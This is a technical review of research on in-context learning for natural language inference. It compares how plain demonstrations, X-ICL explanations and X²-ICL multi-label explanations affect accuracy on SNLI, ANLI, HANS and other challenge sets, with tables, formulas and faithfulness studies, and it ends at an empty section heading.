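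On HANS, label bias is easy to mistake for the overlap shortcut. All HANS pairs have complete overlap, so a model that always predicts entailment gets the same score as one that follows the overlap rule. With reasoning, text-davinci-001 scored 99% on entailments and 2% on non-entailments, which may just mean that it nearly always predicted entailment. PaLM's plain-prompt results are better evidence of a structural shortcut, because PaLM got 97% of the rearranged non-entailments right but only 27% of those with a complete clause. Si and colleagues' design avoids the problem, because a model that always gives the same answer scores 50% for both rules.

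### Small prompt changes on ANLI

If demonstrations mainly help a model recognise the task, irrelevant details of the prompt might change its answers. *The ICL Consistency Test* (Weber, Bruni and Hupkes, 2023) checks this by using 96 versions of the prompt on the same 600 items from each of two datasets, ANLI and MultiNLI. The versions differ in the wording of the instructions, the number of demonstrations (two or five) and whether the demonstrations' labels are balanced, among other things. The published results are for ANLI and cover the same eight LLaMA and Alpaca models.

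Accuracy for the large models ranged from below chance to 67%, depending on the prompt. That range is far wider than the 8 to 10 points that He and colleagues attribute to SNLI demonstrations. Different instructions could also give similar accuracy while getting different items right, so the test measures agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the model gives the same answer with two versions of the prompt, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If a model uses all three labels equally often, $p_e$ is one third. The highest kappa for any model and any prompt change was 0.75, which under that assumption means that about one answer in six changed. Most prompt changes had a larger effect.

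The choice of instructions mattered most, and label balance mattered relatively little. However, accuracy fell when the demonstrations showed only one label or came from a paraphrase task, and both changes hurt larger models more. Instruction-tuned models were more consistent than base models, and their consistency improved with size. Larger base models were no more consistent than smaller ones.

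An ANLI score from one prompt is therefore weak evidence about these models, and a difference between two sets of demonstrations may disappear when the prompt is reworded. Newer models may be less sensitive to wording, but these results don't cover them.

### Theoretical models

Two papers from 2026 study in-context learning under distribution shift in simplified settings. Their main results come from linear models or small models trained for the purpose, and neither paper uses ANLI.

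Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, trained models to classify items from examples in which a misleading feature correlates with the label. The usual training method produced models that relied on that feature. When the training data covered only one task, the models stored the task in their weights and ignored the examples. A modified method matched and sometimes outperformed strong conventional techniques, but the resulting model didn't transfer well to other tasks. Training on a diverse collection of synthetic tasks produced a model that transferred better. These results show that in-context learning can avoid a shortcut after suitable training, but they don't show that a better prompt can make an existing language model avoid it.

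Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, proved a limit on how much a shift can hurt. Their model has one layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism that language models use to combine information from different parts of a prompt. The task is linear regression, fitting a straight-line relationship to examples. The worst-case error $R_\rho$ satisfies

$$R_\rho \le R_0 + C_1\,\rho\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt{N}} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

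where $R_0$ is the error without a shift, $\rho$ is the size of the shift, $d$ is the number of input features, $m$ is the model's capacity (the size of its attention heads) and $N$ is the number of examples in the prompt. $C_1$ and $C_2$ don't depend on $\rho$, $m$ or $N$. The second term stays the same if $\rho$ doubles while $m$ quadruples, so the tolerated shift grows with the square root of capacity. This holds while that term dominates. The third term doesn't depend on $m$, and only more examples reduce it. In simulations, the tolerated shift grew roughly as $m^{0.45}$, close to the predicted $m^{0.5}$.

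Zhang and colleagues also reversed some of the demonstrations' labels for 21 pretrained language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They measured the share of reversed labels at which accuracy fell below 70%. With eight demonstrations, this share was 44% for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, 51% for one with 1.5 billion and 59% for one with 3 billion. The last two values are outside the tested range of 0 to 50%, so they are presumably extrapolations.

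This can be reconciled with the finding that larger models follow reversed labels more readily, because that finding is clearest when every label is reversed. If only a minority are wrong, a model that uses the labels can still learn the correct rule from the rest. A model can also appear robust because it ignores the demonstrations. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was 18 times less sensitive to reversed labels when judging sentiment than when judging whether a text was safe, probably because it could already judge sentiment.

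## Adding written explanations to the demonstrations

A handful of labelled pairs can fit several rules because the labels come without reasons. X-ICL, a method that He and colleagues tested, adds the reason for the label to each demonstration. The model then has to write a reason for the test item as well.

### How X-ICL works

The human-written part comes from e-SNLI, a 2018 version of SNLI in which people explained each pair's label. In one pair, the premise describes a kid doing a skateboard trick and the hypothesis puts the kid in a cafeteria, eating lunch. The explanation for "contradiction" is that the kid can't do both at the same time. X-ICL needs only three such explanations:

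1. The experimenter takes three e-SNLI pairs, one per label, with their human explanations.
2. GPT-3.5-turbo receives these three as examples, followed by another pair and its correct label, and writes a concise explanation of that label. The experimenter repeats this for each of the eight demonstrations.
3. The eight explained pairs go into the prompt of the model under test, followed by the test item.
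4. The tested model writes an explanation and a label.

In step 2, the model knows the correct label and only has to justify it. In step 4, it has to find the label itself. A finished demonstration might look like this (the sentences are invented):

```
Premise: The judge near the lawyers smiled.
Hypothesis: The lawyers smiled.
Explanation: The premise says that the judge smiled. It mentions
the lawyers only to show where the judge was.
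Label: neutral
```

This explanation rules out the word-overlap rule in a way that the bare label "neutral" doesn't. Formally, the tested model now predicts an explanation $r$ together with the label $y$:

$$(\hat{r}, \hat{y}) = \arg\max_{(r,\,y)}\; p_\theta(r, y \mid x, D), \qquad D = \{(x_i, r_i, y_i)\}_{i=1}^{8}$$

When the explanation comes first, as in the version that Honda and Oka describe, this probability is a product of two parts:

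$$p_\theta(r, y \mid x, D) = p_\theta(r \mid x, D)\; p_\theta(y \mid r, x, D)$$

In practice, the model writes one explanation and then the label that follows from it, so a bad explanation can lead it to the wrong label when it would otherwise have chosen the right one. For example, if it has a 40% chance of writing an explanation that leads to neutral and a 30% chance of writing each of two others that lead to entailment, the most likely explanation gives neutral, even though entailment is more likely overall, at 60%.

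### Three sources of explanations

He et al. tested five models from 2023 on SNLI, seven NLI challenge sets, and two paraphrase datasets, QQP (ordinary) and PAWS (adversarial). They ran each experiment four times, with eight new demonstrations each time. They compared explanations written by people, explanations GPT-3.5-turbo wrote after seeing the human examples, and explanations it wrote from an instruction alone. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

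| Model | No explanations | Human | Model-written, with examples | Model-written, without examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.3 | 53.5 | 57.1 | 46.4 |
| Zephyr 7B | 59.8 | 59.3 | 65.5 | 58.1 |
| Vicuna 30B | 61.4 | 59.8 | 65.4 | 58.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 60.3 | 57.7 | 63.6 | 48.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 62.4 | 66.2 | 69.7 | 66.0 |

(These averages include the two ordinary datasets, and they count each ANLI round as a separate test set.)

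Explanations written with examples raised accuracy by 3 to 7 points for all five models. The other two kinds were unreliable. Human explanations raised SNLI accuracy for every model but lowered the overall average for three of the five. Llama 2 gained 3.7 points on SNLI but lost 5.2 on ANLI. Explanations written without examples hurt Llama 2 even more, lowering its accuracy from 54.2% to 35.8% on ANLI, which is close to guessing, and from 63.1% to 37.4% on ISCS.

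The evidence is mixed on whether larger models benefit more. Among three sizes of Llama 2, the gain from explanations written with examples grew with size. Across the five models in the table, however, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 gained the least, about half as much as the 7-billion-parameter Mistral.

### Where the gains were largest

GPT-3.5-turbo's average rose by 7.3 points, but its gains on individual test sets ranged from 3 to 24 points on the NLI challenge sets.

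| Test set | No explanations | Human | Model-written, with examples | Model-written, without examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 71.9 | 78.0 | 75.5 | 71.9 |
| PISP | 51.2 | 59.3 | 75.5 | 61.7 |
| PICD | 64.0 | 72.7 | 76.9 | 67.7 |
| Stress tests | 62.1 | 65.7 | 73.3 | 67.6 |
| ISCS | 64.4 | 69.0 | 74.9 | 68.4 |
| HANS | 72.4 | 71.0 | 76.0 | 71.6 |
| ANLI | 56.1 | 59.8 | 59.6 | 60.4 |
| NaN | 70.0 | 70.5 | 73.1 | 70.2 |

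On the four sets with the largest gains, the main obstacle is misleading words or other surface features. Without explanations, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 8 points lower on PICD, the harder third of SNLI's test set, than on SNLI as a whole, but with explanations it scored slightly higher on PICD than on SNLI.

Kavumba et al. (2023) suggest a mechanism in *Prompting for explanations improves Adversarial NLI. Is this true?* They found that single words that strongly predict the answer when a model outputs only a label become uninformative when the model must also generate an explanation. He et al. class that work with studies of fine-tuning, so it is only indirect evidence about prompting, but it fits the pattern in the table.

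On ANLI, however, the source of the explanations made no clear difference, since the three scores are within a point of each other and varied by about 2 points between runs. Explaining an answer doesn't supply a fact the model lacks or a calculation it missed. In one printed output, the premise gives a film producer's date of birth and the year of his Academy Award nomination, and the hypothesis is that he was 43 when nominated. He turned 42 that year, so the correct label is contradiction, but the model's explanation is that the premise doesn't give his age, and its answer is neutral. In another, the hypothesis changes a director's name from Lee Doo-yong to Lee Doo-dong. The model's explanation is that the change is a spelling error, and its answer is entailment.

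The small gain on ANLI is also partly due to the demonstrations, which came from ANLI itself. With SNLI demonstrations instead, explanations raised GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy by 12.4 points on ANLI's first round, to 65.0%, and by 9.3 points on the second, to 53.2%. With ANLI's own demonstrations, the gains were only 6.1 and 2.7 points. For this model, then, much of the benefit of explanations on ANLI came from making up for unsuitable demonstrations.

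The accuracy gap is misleading here too. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the gap between SNLI and the average of the challenge sets fell from 10.5 to 5.6 points. Zephyr improved on every challenge set, but its gap rose from 9.9 to 10.5 points because it improved even more on SNLI.

### What makes an explanation useful

A prompt with explanations is longer than one without, and the extra text might help regardless of its content. To test this, He and colleagues shuffled the explanations among the demonstrations, so that each premise-hypothesis pair had another pair's explanation. In a second test, they used unrelated human explanations. GPT-3.5-turbo was much less accurate with either kind of mismatched explanation than with none.

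Unlike irrelevant explanations, random labels do little harm, as Min and colleagues had found. One likely reason for the difference is that the model imitates what it sees. If the explanations in the prompt have nothing to do with their pairs, the model may write an irrelevant explanation for the test item and then base its label on it. The control therefore shows that irrelevant explanations are harmful, but it doesn't prove that good ones teach the model how to reason. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step, with no explanations in the demonstrations, worked about as well as X-ICL on ANLI.

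It is less obvious why human explanations do worse than GPT-3.5-turbo's. Four of the paper's authors rated 100 of each, and three preferred GPT-3.5-turbo's. That can't be the whole reason, though, because the explanations GPT-3.5-turbo wrote without examples did worse than human ones for four of the five models.

He et al. attribute the weakness of the human explanations to copying. When prompted with these explanations, Zephyr tended to repeat the test item instead of explaining it. For the premise "None of them supported her" and the hypothesis "One of them supported her", it wrote that if none of them supported her, then one of them did not. They confirmed the tendency on NaN with ROUGE-L, which measures how long a sequence of words two texts share. Zephyr's explanations overlapped less with the test items when it was prompted with model-written explanations.

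However, an explanation that copies less doesn't necessarily offer more insight. In the second example from the same comparison, the supposedly better explanation consists only of the claims that the hypothesis is a direct result of the premise and that the label is entailment. It contains no reasoning, but it does name the relation between the two sentences, which may be enough to keep the model on the task.

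The explanations written without examples had a simpler fault: they were too long, and long explanations were more often inconsistent. When He and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo for shorter ones, averaging 27 tokens, the results improved sharply:

| Tested model | Long, without examples | Short, without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 46.4 | 56.2 | 57.1 |
| Zephyr 7B | 58.1 | 62.3 | 65.5 |
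| Vicuna 30B | 58.8 | 63.4 | 65.4 |

(For Vicuna, the last figure is from the main results. The paper's comparison of lengths gives 62.1, which would put the short explanations ahead, and doesn't explain the difference.)

Shortening the explanations recovered more than half of the loss for each model, and nearly all of it for Mistral. The three human examples may therefore have been useful mainly as a guide to length and style. The method worked even though one of them seems to be mislabelled. Its premise describes a man jumping off his skateboard on top of a cement ramp, and its hypothesis describes almost the same thing, but its label is neutral. The comparison didn't include Llama 2, which lost the most from long explanations.

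Which model writes the explanations also matters, but less. Vicuna's accuracy, averaged over SNLI and the challenge sets, was 60.3% with its own explanations, 62.1% with Llama 2's and 63.5% with GPT-3.5-turbo's. All three scores were 3.8 to 6.9 points higher than its accuracy with human explanations.

### Earlier results with explanations

Two years before X-ICL, explanations looked much less promising for NLI. In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) gave four models 32 e-SNLI demonstrations with human explanations placed before or after the label. They tested on 250 e-SNLI pairs, so there was no distribution shift.

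| Model | Labels only | Explanation before label | Explanation after label |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 175B | 44.0% | 39.3% | 43.4% |
| GPT-3 (davinci) | 43.3% | 40.4% | 48.7% |
| InstructGPT (text-davinci-001) | 56.8% | 41.8% | 59.4% |
| text-davinci-002 | 69.1% | 75.6% | 69.4% |

Explaining before answering lowered InstructGPT's accuracy by 15 points. It helped only text-davinci-002, and even that 6.5-point gain is uncertain because accuracy with explanations had a standard deviation of 7.6 points across sets of demonstrations. Explaining after answering was safer because the model's own explanation comes too late to change the answer, although the explanations in the demonstrations can still affect the label.

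Ye and Durrett point out that the early successes with written reasoning came from tasks that resemble running a program, such as adding integers. NLI is less mechanical, and the models of 2022 were often worse at explaining an answer than at giving one. The 2023 models that He and colleagues tested all gained on SNLI from human explanations, though Mistral gained only 0.2 points. The early failures were therefore probably due more to weak models than to the task.

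The paper's other finding has held up better. Ye and Durrett read InstructGPT's explanations and judged 98.8% of them consistent with the label the model chose, but only 62.0% of those labels were correct. The model could justify a wrong answer about as readily as a right one, so a convincing explanation is poor evidence that the label is right.

An explanation can still help to identify errors. Ye and Durrett scored each explanation by the share of its words that also appear in the premise, then trained a small linear model to adjust the label probabilities using that score. With 128 labelled pairs, this raised InstructGPT's accuracy from 59.4% to 68.5%. The same adjustment without the score reached 65.4%, so the explanations contributed about 3 points. Ye and Durrett compared explanations written with the same prompt, where more overlap can mean less invented content. The finding that copying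 is a bad sign came from He and colleagues' comparison of different prompts, one of which encouraged copying throughout.

### Newer models and models trained to reason

X-ICL helps newer models less. Honda and Oka repeated the method with five models from 2024 and 2025, using explanations written by GPT-4o. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from adding explanations to plain demonstrations.

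| Model | SNLI | HANS | NaN | PISP | Stress tests | ANLI R1 | ANLI R2 | ANLI R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −1.0 | −1.7 | +2.3 | +3.5 | +3.3 | +4.9 | +2.8 | +3.5 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | −4.1 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −2.4 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.2 | +1.5 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | −2.5 | +5.2 | +1.7 | +2.4 | +0.3 | +6.1 | +2.0 | +6.3 |
| Phi-4 | +4.6 | +3.1 | +4.3 | +4.5 | +3.9 | +3.4 | 0.0 | +1.1 |
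| DeepSeek-R1-8B | +3.7 | +3.8 | +4.7 | +4.5 | +1.4 | +5.0 | +1.4 | +0.7 |

Four of the models gained about 3 points on average across the challenge sets, and Gemini-1.5-Pro gained nothing. GPT-3.5-turbo had gained about 7.5 points on the same sets, nearly half from PISP alone. The newer models start far higher on PISP, at 63% to 81%, so explanations have fewer shortcut errors to correct. The three commercial models also lost accuracy on SNLI. Honda and Oka suggest that model-written explanations don't quite follow the distribution of the original pairs and labels, and so pull the model away from SNLI's conventions.

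DeepSeek-R1-8B is the only one of the five models trained to reason in writing before it answers, and explanations raised all eight of its scores. But it is a small model that started from low scores, and no tests of X-ICL on stronger reasoning models seem to have been published. The closest evidence on NLI comes from *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven open reasoning models without demonstrations on the ChaosNLI pairs, before and after they wrote out their reasoning. Accuracy on the SNLI pairs rose for all seven, from an average of 66% to 77%. On the MultiNLI pairs, it fell for five of the seven, and the average barely changed. Written reasoning therefore doesn't seem to improve accuracy reliably on pairs that people also dispute.

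In mathematics and science, worked examples can harm reasoning models. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, gave five such models high-quality solutions to problems similar to the test problem. A single solution reduced accuracy by roughly 6 to 16% on a mathematics competition and by 1 to 5% on a set of difficult science questions, and more solutions lowered accuracy further. The models sometimes copied steps from a problem that only looked similar, and sometimes failed to apply a method that would have worked. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that worked examples no longer improve strong models' mathematical reasoning and mainly show them the expected output format.

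The source of the examples matters here too. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested Mathstral, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, on school word problems. It scored 83.8% with no examples, at most 74.2% with solutions from the dataset, and 81.6% to 83.6% with solutions it had written itself. Pushkin and colleagues think that imitating an unfamiliar style distracts a model from the problem. That could also partly explain why human explanations did poorly in X-ICL.

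This evidence doesn't establish how X-ICL would affect a strong reasoning model on ANLI. Its explanations are a sentence or two long, so the model would have less to copy than from a full solution. But a model that already reasons before answering has less to gain from being shown how to reason.

### Whether the explanations are faithful

An explanation is faithful if it gives the factors that actually produced the label. He et al. warn that their explanations may not be faithful and can contain invented information. Seven evaluators were satisfied with 85.9% of 280 explanations from GPT-3.5-turbo, but they saw only items that the model had labelled correctly. They judged how good each explanation was, not whether it gave the model's real reason for the label.

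Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, tested the faithfulness of explanations by inserting a random word into an item and checking whether the label changed and whether the new explanation mentioned the word. In one e-SNLI item, an older man is sweeping the ground near a building, and the hypothesis is that he is outdoors. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave neutral a probability of 99.8%. With "greyish" added to describe the building, it gave entailment a probability of 93.8%. Its new explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, which was just as true of the original item, and it didn't mention the colour.

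A simple score would be the share of label-changing words that the explanations mention, but a model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole input every time. Siegel and colleagues therefore also use the correlation between two yes-or-no variables: whether a word changed the label ($I$) and whether the explanation mentioned it ($E$). Suppose that 20 of 100 inserted words change the label, and that the explanations mention 12 of those 20 and 16 of the other 80. Then

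$$\text{corr}(E, I) = \frac{12 \cdot 64 - 8 \cdot 16}{\sqrt{20 \cdot 80 \cdot 28 \cdot 72}} \approx 0.36$$

A score of 1 would mean that the explanations mention exactly the words that mattered. Across 75 models with up to 72 billion parameters, larger and more capable models gave more faithful explanations on every measure. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found the same trend with a different test, in which a model explains its label by editing the input so that the label should change. On e-SNLI, faithfulness rose from 0.20 for the smallest Llama model to 0.89 for the largest, and from 0.51 to 0.94 for Qwen models.

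A label can also depend on an explanation that isn't faithful in this sense. Chen and colleagues gave models reasoning that other models had written, and the text accounted for about 99% of the variation in accuracy, while the model reading it accounted for almost none. Most of that influence appeared only in the last part of the reasoning, which usually states the conclusion. The written reasoning determined the answer, but it may not have shown why the model that wrote it reached that conclusion.

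## Explaining every possible label before choosing

With X-ICL, a single bad explanation can lead the model to the wrong label. Honda and Oka designed X²-ICL to avoid this. The model writes an explanation for entailment, one for neutral and one for contradiction before it chooses a label.

### How X²-ICL works

The procedure extends X-ICL:

1. The experimenter takes eight labelled pairs, plus the three human explanations that X-ICL uses as examples.
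2. GPT-4o explains each of the eight pairs three times, each time with a different label presented as the correct one. Of the 24 explanations, 8 defend the correct label and 16 defend a wrong one.
3. Each demonstration contains the pair, an instruction, the three explanations and the correct label.
4. The tested model writes three explanations for the test item, followed by a label.

A demonstration looks roughly like this (the sentences are invented and the instruction is paraphrased):

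```
Premise: The judge near the lawyers smiled.
Hypothesis: The lawyers smiled.
Instruction: Give the reasoning for every label, then pick the
label whose reasoning is most valid.
Possible reasoning for entailment: The lawyers were next to a
smiling judge, so they were probably smiling too.
Possible reasoning for neutral: Only the judge is said to have
smiled. The lawyers may or may not have done so.
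Possible reasoning for contradiction: The premise singles out the
judge, which suggests that the lawyers didn't smile.
Label: neutral
```

Honda and Oka describe the explanations as a latent variable, which is something that isn't in the data but helps to account for it. An NLI dataset contains pairs $x$ and labels $y$, but not the reasons $r$ that connect them. In full, the probability of a label is

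$$p(y \mid x) = \int p(y \mid r, x)\, p(r \mid x)\, dr$$

This is the label's probability given a particular set of reasons, averaged over all possible sets and weighted by how likely each one is. The variable $r$ has one part per label, $r = (r_{\text{ent}}, r_{\text{neu}}, r_{\text{con}})$. X-ICL's demonstrations fill in only the part for the correct label, while X²-ICL's fill in all three. For a test item, the model then predicts

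$$\hat{r} \sim p_\theta(r \mid x, D), \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\max_y\; p_\theta(y \mid \hat{r}_{\text{ent}}, \hat{r}_{\text{neu}}, \hat{r}_{\text{con}}, x, D)$$

The model writes only one set of explanations, so it doesn't compute the average in the first formula. Unlike in X-ICL, its context includes an argument for every label when it chooses one.

One of the published ANLI outputs shows how this can help. The premise describes David Carter, a football player born in November 1953 who played nine seasons in the NFL, and the hypothesis is that he played there until he was 52. GPT-4o's explanations, in paraphrase, were:

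- **Entailment:** the premise doesn't give the years he played, so it can't confirm or deny the hypothesis.
- **Neutral:** he played nine seasons, but his age at retirement is uncertain.
- **Contradiction:** at 52 he would have been playing in 2005, which is unlikely given the usual length of an NFL career and his nine seasons.

The model correctly chose contradiction. With X-ICL, it noted that the years were missing and answered neutral. The explanation for entailment doesn't support entailment, which may be a useful sign that the label is wrong.

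### Results for five models

The table gives percentage accuracy with X²-ICL, with the change from plain demonstrations in brackets, in percentage points. As before, each score is an average over four sets of eight demonstrations.

| Model | SNLI | HANS | NaN | PISP | Stress tests | ANLI R1 | ANLI R2 | ANLI R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.3 (−0.7) | 88.9 (+0.8) | 78.8 (+2.8) | 83.8 (+5.9) | 82.4 (+4.1) | 77.4 (+6.7) | 67.6 (+6.6) | 67.7 (+6.1) |
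| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 82.7 (−7.1) | 88.4 (+1.6) | 76.6 (+1.2) | 80.3 (−0.3) | 85.6 (+1.3) | 75.5 (+1.4) | 66.8 (+2.3) | 67.1 (+3.0) |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 84.0 (−3.2) | 85.4 (+12.4) | 76.1 (+1.8) | 83.7 (+10.8) | 82.5 (+2.1) | 74.9 (+5.7) | 65.9 (+4.2) | 67.4 (+7.8) |
| Phi-4 | 80.5 (−5.0) | 84.5 (+3.5) | 77.7 (+3.5) | 78.4 (+6.7) | 80.2 (+5.9) | 75.4 (+5.1) | 63.3 (+3.1) | 63.4 (+2.2) |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 66.1 (+6.6) | 81.7 (+7.0) | 70.5 (+5.7) | 68.7 (+6.0) | 68.1 (+2.1) | 63.6 (+7.7) | 52.1 (+3.0) | 49.7 (−0.2) |

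Averaged over the seven challenge sets, X²-ICL improves on plain demonstrations by between 1.5 points (Gemini-1.5-Pro) and 6.4 points (Gemini-2.0-Flash). Much of this gain comes from having any explanation at all, since the improvement over X-ICL is 1.4 to 3.0 points. GPT-4o's mean over the three ANLI rounds was 64.4% with plain demonstrations, 68.2% with X-ICL and 70.9% with X²-ICL.

X²-ICL had the highest score of the three methods in 30 of the 35 combinations of model and challenge set, and trailed by less than 1 point in the other five. Plain demonstrations did better for Gemini-1.5-Pro on PISP. X-ICL did better for Gemini-1.5-Pro and Phi-4 on NaN, for Gemini-2.0-Flash on ANLI's first round, and for DeepSeek-R1-8B on ANLI's third round. The clearest failure was outside NLI, on the adversarial paraphrase dataset PAWS, where DeepSeek-R1-8B's score fell from 48.6% to 42.0% while the other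 four models gained 5 to 8 points.

Some of the individual wins are too small to be strong evidence. With GPT-4o, the lead over X-ICL on ANLI's first round is 1.8 points, or about five pairs if the test set has 260. The two methods gave different answers on 42 items in the outputs that Honda and Oka analysed for that round, and a net difference of five among those 42 could easily be chance. The consistency across models is better evidence, but the 35 comparisons aren't independent because all the models were tested on the same datasets.

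The ANLI results also come from the "hard subsets", which may contain the pairs with the most disputed labels. Weighing a case for each label may help more on these pairs, so the gain on the full ANLI test sets could be smaller.

### Which part of the method helps

To find out why X²-ICL beats X-ICL, Honda and Oka tested several simpler prompts with GPT-4o on ANLI.

| Prompt | R1 | R2 | R3 | Mean |
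|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain demonstrations | 70.7 | 61.1 | 61.6 | 64.4 |
| X-ICL | 75.6 | 63.9 | 65.1 | 68.2 |
| X-ICL, with an instruction that names the labels | 74.5 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 68.1 |
| X-ICL, majority vote over three answers | 76.0 | 65.6 | 65.5 | 69.0 |
| Plain demonstrations, "think step by step" | 74.9 | 65.6 | 66.0 | 68.8 |
| The same, asked to consider why each label could be correct | 74.4 | 65.6 | 65.7 | 68.5 |
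| X²-ICL | 77.4 | 67.6 | 67.7 | 70.9 |

Giving X-ICL an instruction that lists the three labels made no difference, so X²-ICL's gain doesn't come simply from making clear that the model has to choose among several labels.

With GPT-4o on ANLI, "Let's think step by step" did as well as X-ICL, so the eight explanations in X-ICL's prompt did not measurably improve accuracy over a general request to reason. However, results with the general request were less stable across sets of demonstrations, with a standard deviation in accuracy of 4.4 points on the first round, compared with 0.9 for X-ICL and 0.5 for X²-ICL.

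Asking GPT-4o to explore why each label could be correct didn't help either. Honda and Oka found that the model often produced ordinary step-by-step reasoning instead. They conclude that models need demonstrations to learn this kind of structured reasoning. But a clearer format might have been enough without explained demonstrations, and they didn't test a prompt with three headings to fill in, one per label. They ran these comparisons only with GPT-4o and only on ANLI, so we don't know whether step-by-step prompting lowers its accuracy on SNLI.

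### Voting over several answers

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, is the main alternative way to consider more than one line of reasoning. A model answers the same question several times with some randomness in its choice of words. The experimenter then takes the most common label and ignores the explanations. In effect, this approximates the average in the latent-variable formula, a step that X-ICL and X²-ICL skip.

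Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, tested it on PaLM 540B:

| Method | ANLI R1 | ANLI R2 | ANLI R3 | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 69.1 | 55.8 | 55.8 | 85.8 |
| One reasoned answer | 68.8 | 58.9 | 60.6 | 81.0 |
| Majority vote | 78.5 | 64.5 | 63.4 | 88.4 |

Using a single answer with reasoning lowered accuracy on e-SNLI, the ordinary data, by nearly 5 points, while voting raised it above the no-reasoning score. Voting also improved all three scores on ANLI, the challenge set.

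That is a much larger benefit than the 0.9 points Honda and Oka found from voting with GPT-4o. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues' main experiments used 40 answers per question, whereas Honda and Oka used three, to match the number of labels. If a model answers entailment 60% of the time and neutral 40% of the time, a vote over three answers gives entailment 65% of the time, and a vote over 40 gives it about 90%. PaLM's single answers were also less accurate than GPT-4o's on the e-SNLI pairs, so there may have been more random errors for voting to correct.

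The comparison with three votes is reasonable in terms of output length, since three X-ICL answers contain about as much text as one X²-ICL answer. It doesn't show that X²-ICL would beat voting over more answers. Wang and colleagues report that 5 or 10 answers usually bring most of the benefit of voting, so it would be worth comparing X²-ICL with voting over that many answers on both ANLI and SNLI.

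Voting works well only when the reasoning itself varies. *Rationale-Augmented Ensembles in Language Models* (2022) also used PaLM 540B, and took votes over prompts with the demonstrations in different orders. Accuracy on ANLI's first two rounds was 72.0% and 60.7% when the model always wrote its most likely answer to each prompt, and rose to 78.7% and 64.9% when it sampled its answers with some randomness.

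### The cost on ordinary data

X²-ICL lowered SNLI accuracy for four of the five models. The next table shows how this affects the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between SNLI and the average of the three ANLI rounds.

| Model | Change on SNLI | Change on ANLI | Gap, plain demonstrations | Gap, X²-ICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.7 | +6.5 | 26.5 | 19.3 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | −7.1 | +2.3 | 22.3 | 12.9 |
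| Gemini-2.0-Flash | −3.2 | +5.9 | 23.6 | 14.6 |
| Phi-4 | −5.0 | +3.4 | 21.5 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | +6.6 | +3.5 | 7.9 | 11.0 |

The gap between SNLI and ANLI shrank the most for Gemini-1.5-Pro, by 9.4 points, but about 7.1 of those points came from doing worse on SNLI. Its ANLI mean rose only from 67.5% to 69.8%. GPT-4o's gap shrank by less, but nearly all of that reduction came from improvement on ANLI. DeepSeek-R1-8B did better on both datasets, but its gap grew because it improved more on SNLI.

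Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many hard items a system will meet. If X²-ICL costs $L$ points on ordinary items and gains $G$ points on hard ones, it raises overall accuracy when the share of hard items $q$ satisfies

$$q > \frac{L}{L + G}$$

With SNLI as the ordinary data and ANLI as the hard data, the threshold is about 10% for GPT-4o, 35% for Gemini-2.0-Flash, 59% for Phi-4 and 76% for Gemini-1.5-Pro. So plain demonstrations work better for Gemini-1.5-Pro unless more than three quarters of the items are as hard as ANLI's.

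Honda and Oka offer two explanations for the loss. One, which they also apply to X-ICL, is that model-written explanations pull the model away from SNLI's patterns. This fits Gemini-1.5-Pro, which lost 4.1 of its 7.1 points as soon as the demonstrations contained any explanations. It doesn't fit Phi-4, whose SNLI accuracy rose from 85.5% to 90.0% with X-ICL and dropped to 80.5% only when X²-ICL added explanations for the other labels.

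Honda and Oka's other explanation is that SNLI gives each pair a single label even when people disagree, and that datasets may settle doubtful cases differently. SNLI's rule that both sentences describe the same scene could be one such difference. A model that has just argued for neutral because the sentences might describe different scenes may be more likely to choose neutral. Nobody seems to have checked this, since the published error analysis covers only ANLI. Honda and Oka suggest testing the method on ChaosNLI, where each pair has 100 human labels.

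Language models seem to find arguments for a label too easily. In *EVADE* (2025), models had to write every distinct explanation they could find for each label of an NLI pair. They tended to produce explanations for all three labels, which is unlikely to match how people's judgements vary. The existence of an explanation is therefore weak evidence that a label is reasonable, and X²-ICL relies on the model to distinguish strong explanations from weak ones.

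Explaining can also reduce accuracy on tasks other than NLI. X²-ICL lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary paraphrase pairs from 83.7% to 78.9%, and Phi-4's from 81.1% to 70.8%. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026) found that few-shot image classification generally became less accurate when models had to explain their decisions. However, Llama 4 Scout's accuracy on a set of textures rose from 76.4% to 86.1% when it wrote explanations in a structured, logic-like form.

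Honda and Oka propose using X²-ICL only on the items that need it, which requires a way to identify those items in advance. Agreement among sampled answers might help, since Wang and colleagues found that it correlated with accuracy on mathematical word problems, but no one has published a test of it for this purpose.

### How the answers change

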